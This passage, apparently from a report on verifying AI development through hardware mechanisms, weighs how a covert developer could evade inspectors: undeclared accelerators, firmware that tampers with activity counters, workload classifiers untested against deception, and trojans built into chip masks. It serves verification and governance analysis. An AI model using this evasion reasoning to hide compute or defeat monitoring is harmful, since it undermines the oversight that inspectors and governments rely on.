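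Some other verification proposals are more exposed to software attacks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that manufacturers could add some monitoring functions through firmware or driver updates alone. Existing accelerators also have counters that record how much work they do. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile party, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

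A developer with undeclared accelerators could train on those instead and would not need to corrupt the replay. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 hidden accelerators could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 116 days. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have already reached countries under US export controls, so hiding chips is a practical concern.

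According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal the heat from a large hidden data center, and electricity records can reveal its unusually high consumption. But neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that classifies a computer's workload has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

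For most cheaters, undeclared chips or malicious software would be a better first choice than a trojan. A trojan becomes more attractive once inspectors have located the large data centers and taken control of the replay software. Even then, a covert adversary would run a lasting risk. The adversary can delete malicious firmware after an inspection, but a trojan in the masks would remain in every accelerator the inspector had bought, and an examiner might find it years later.
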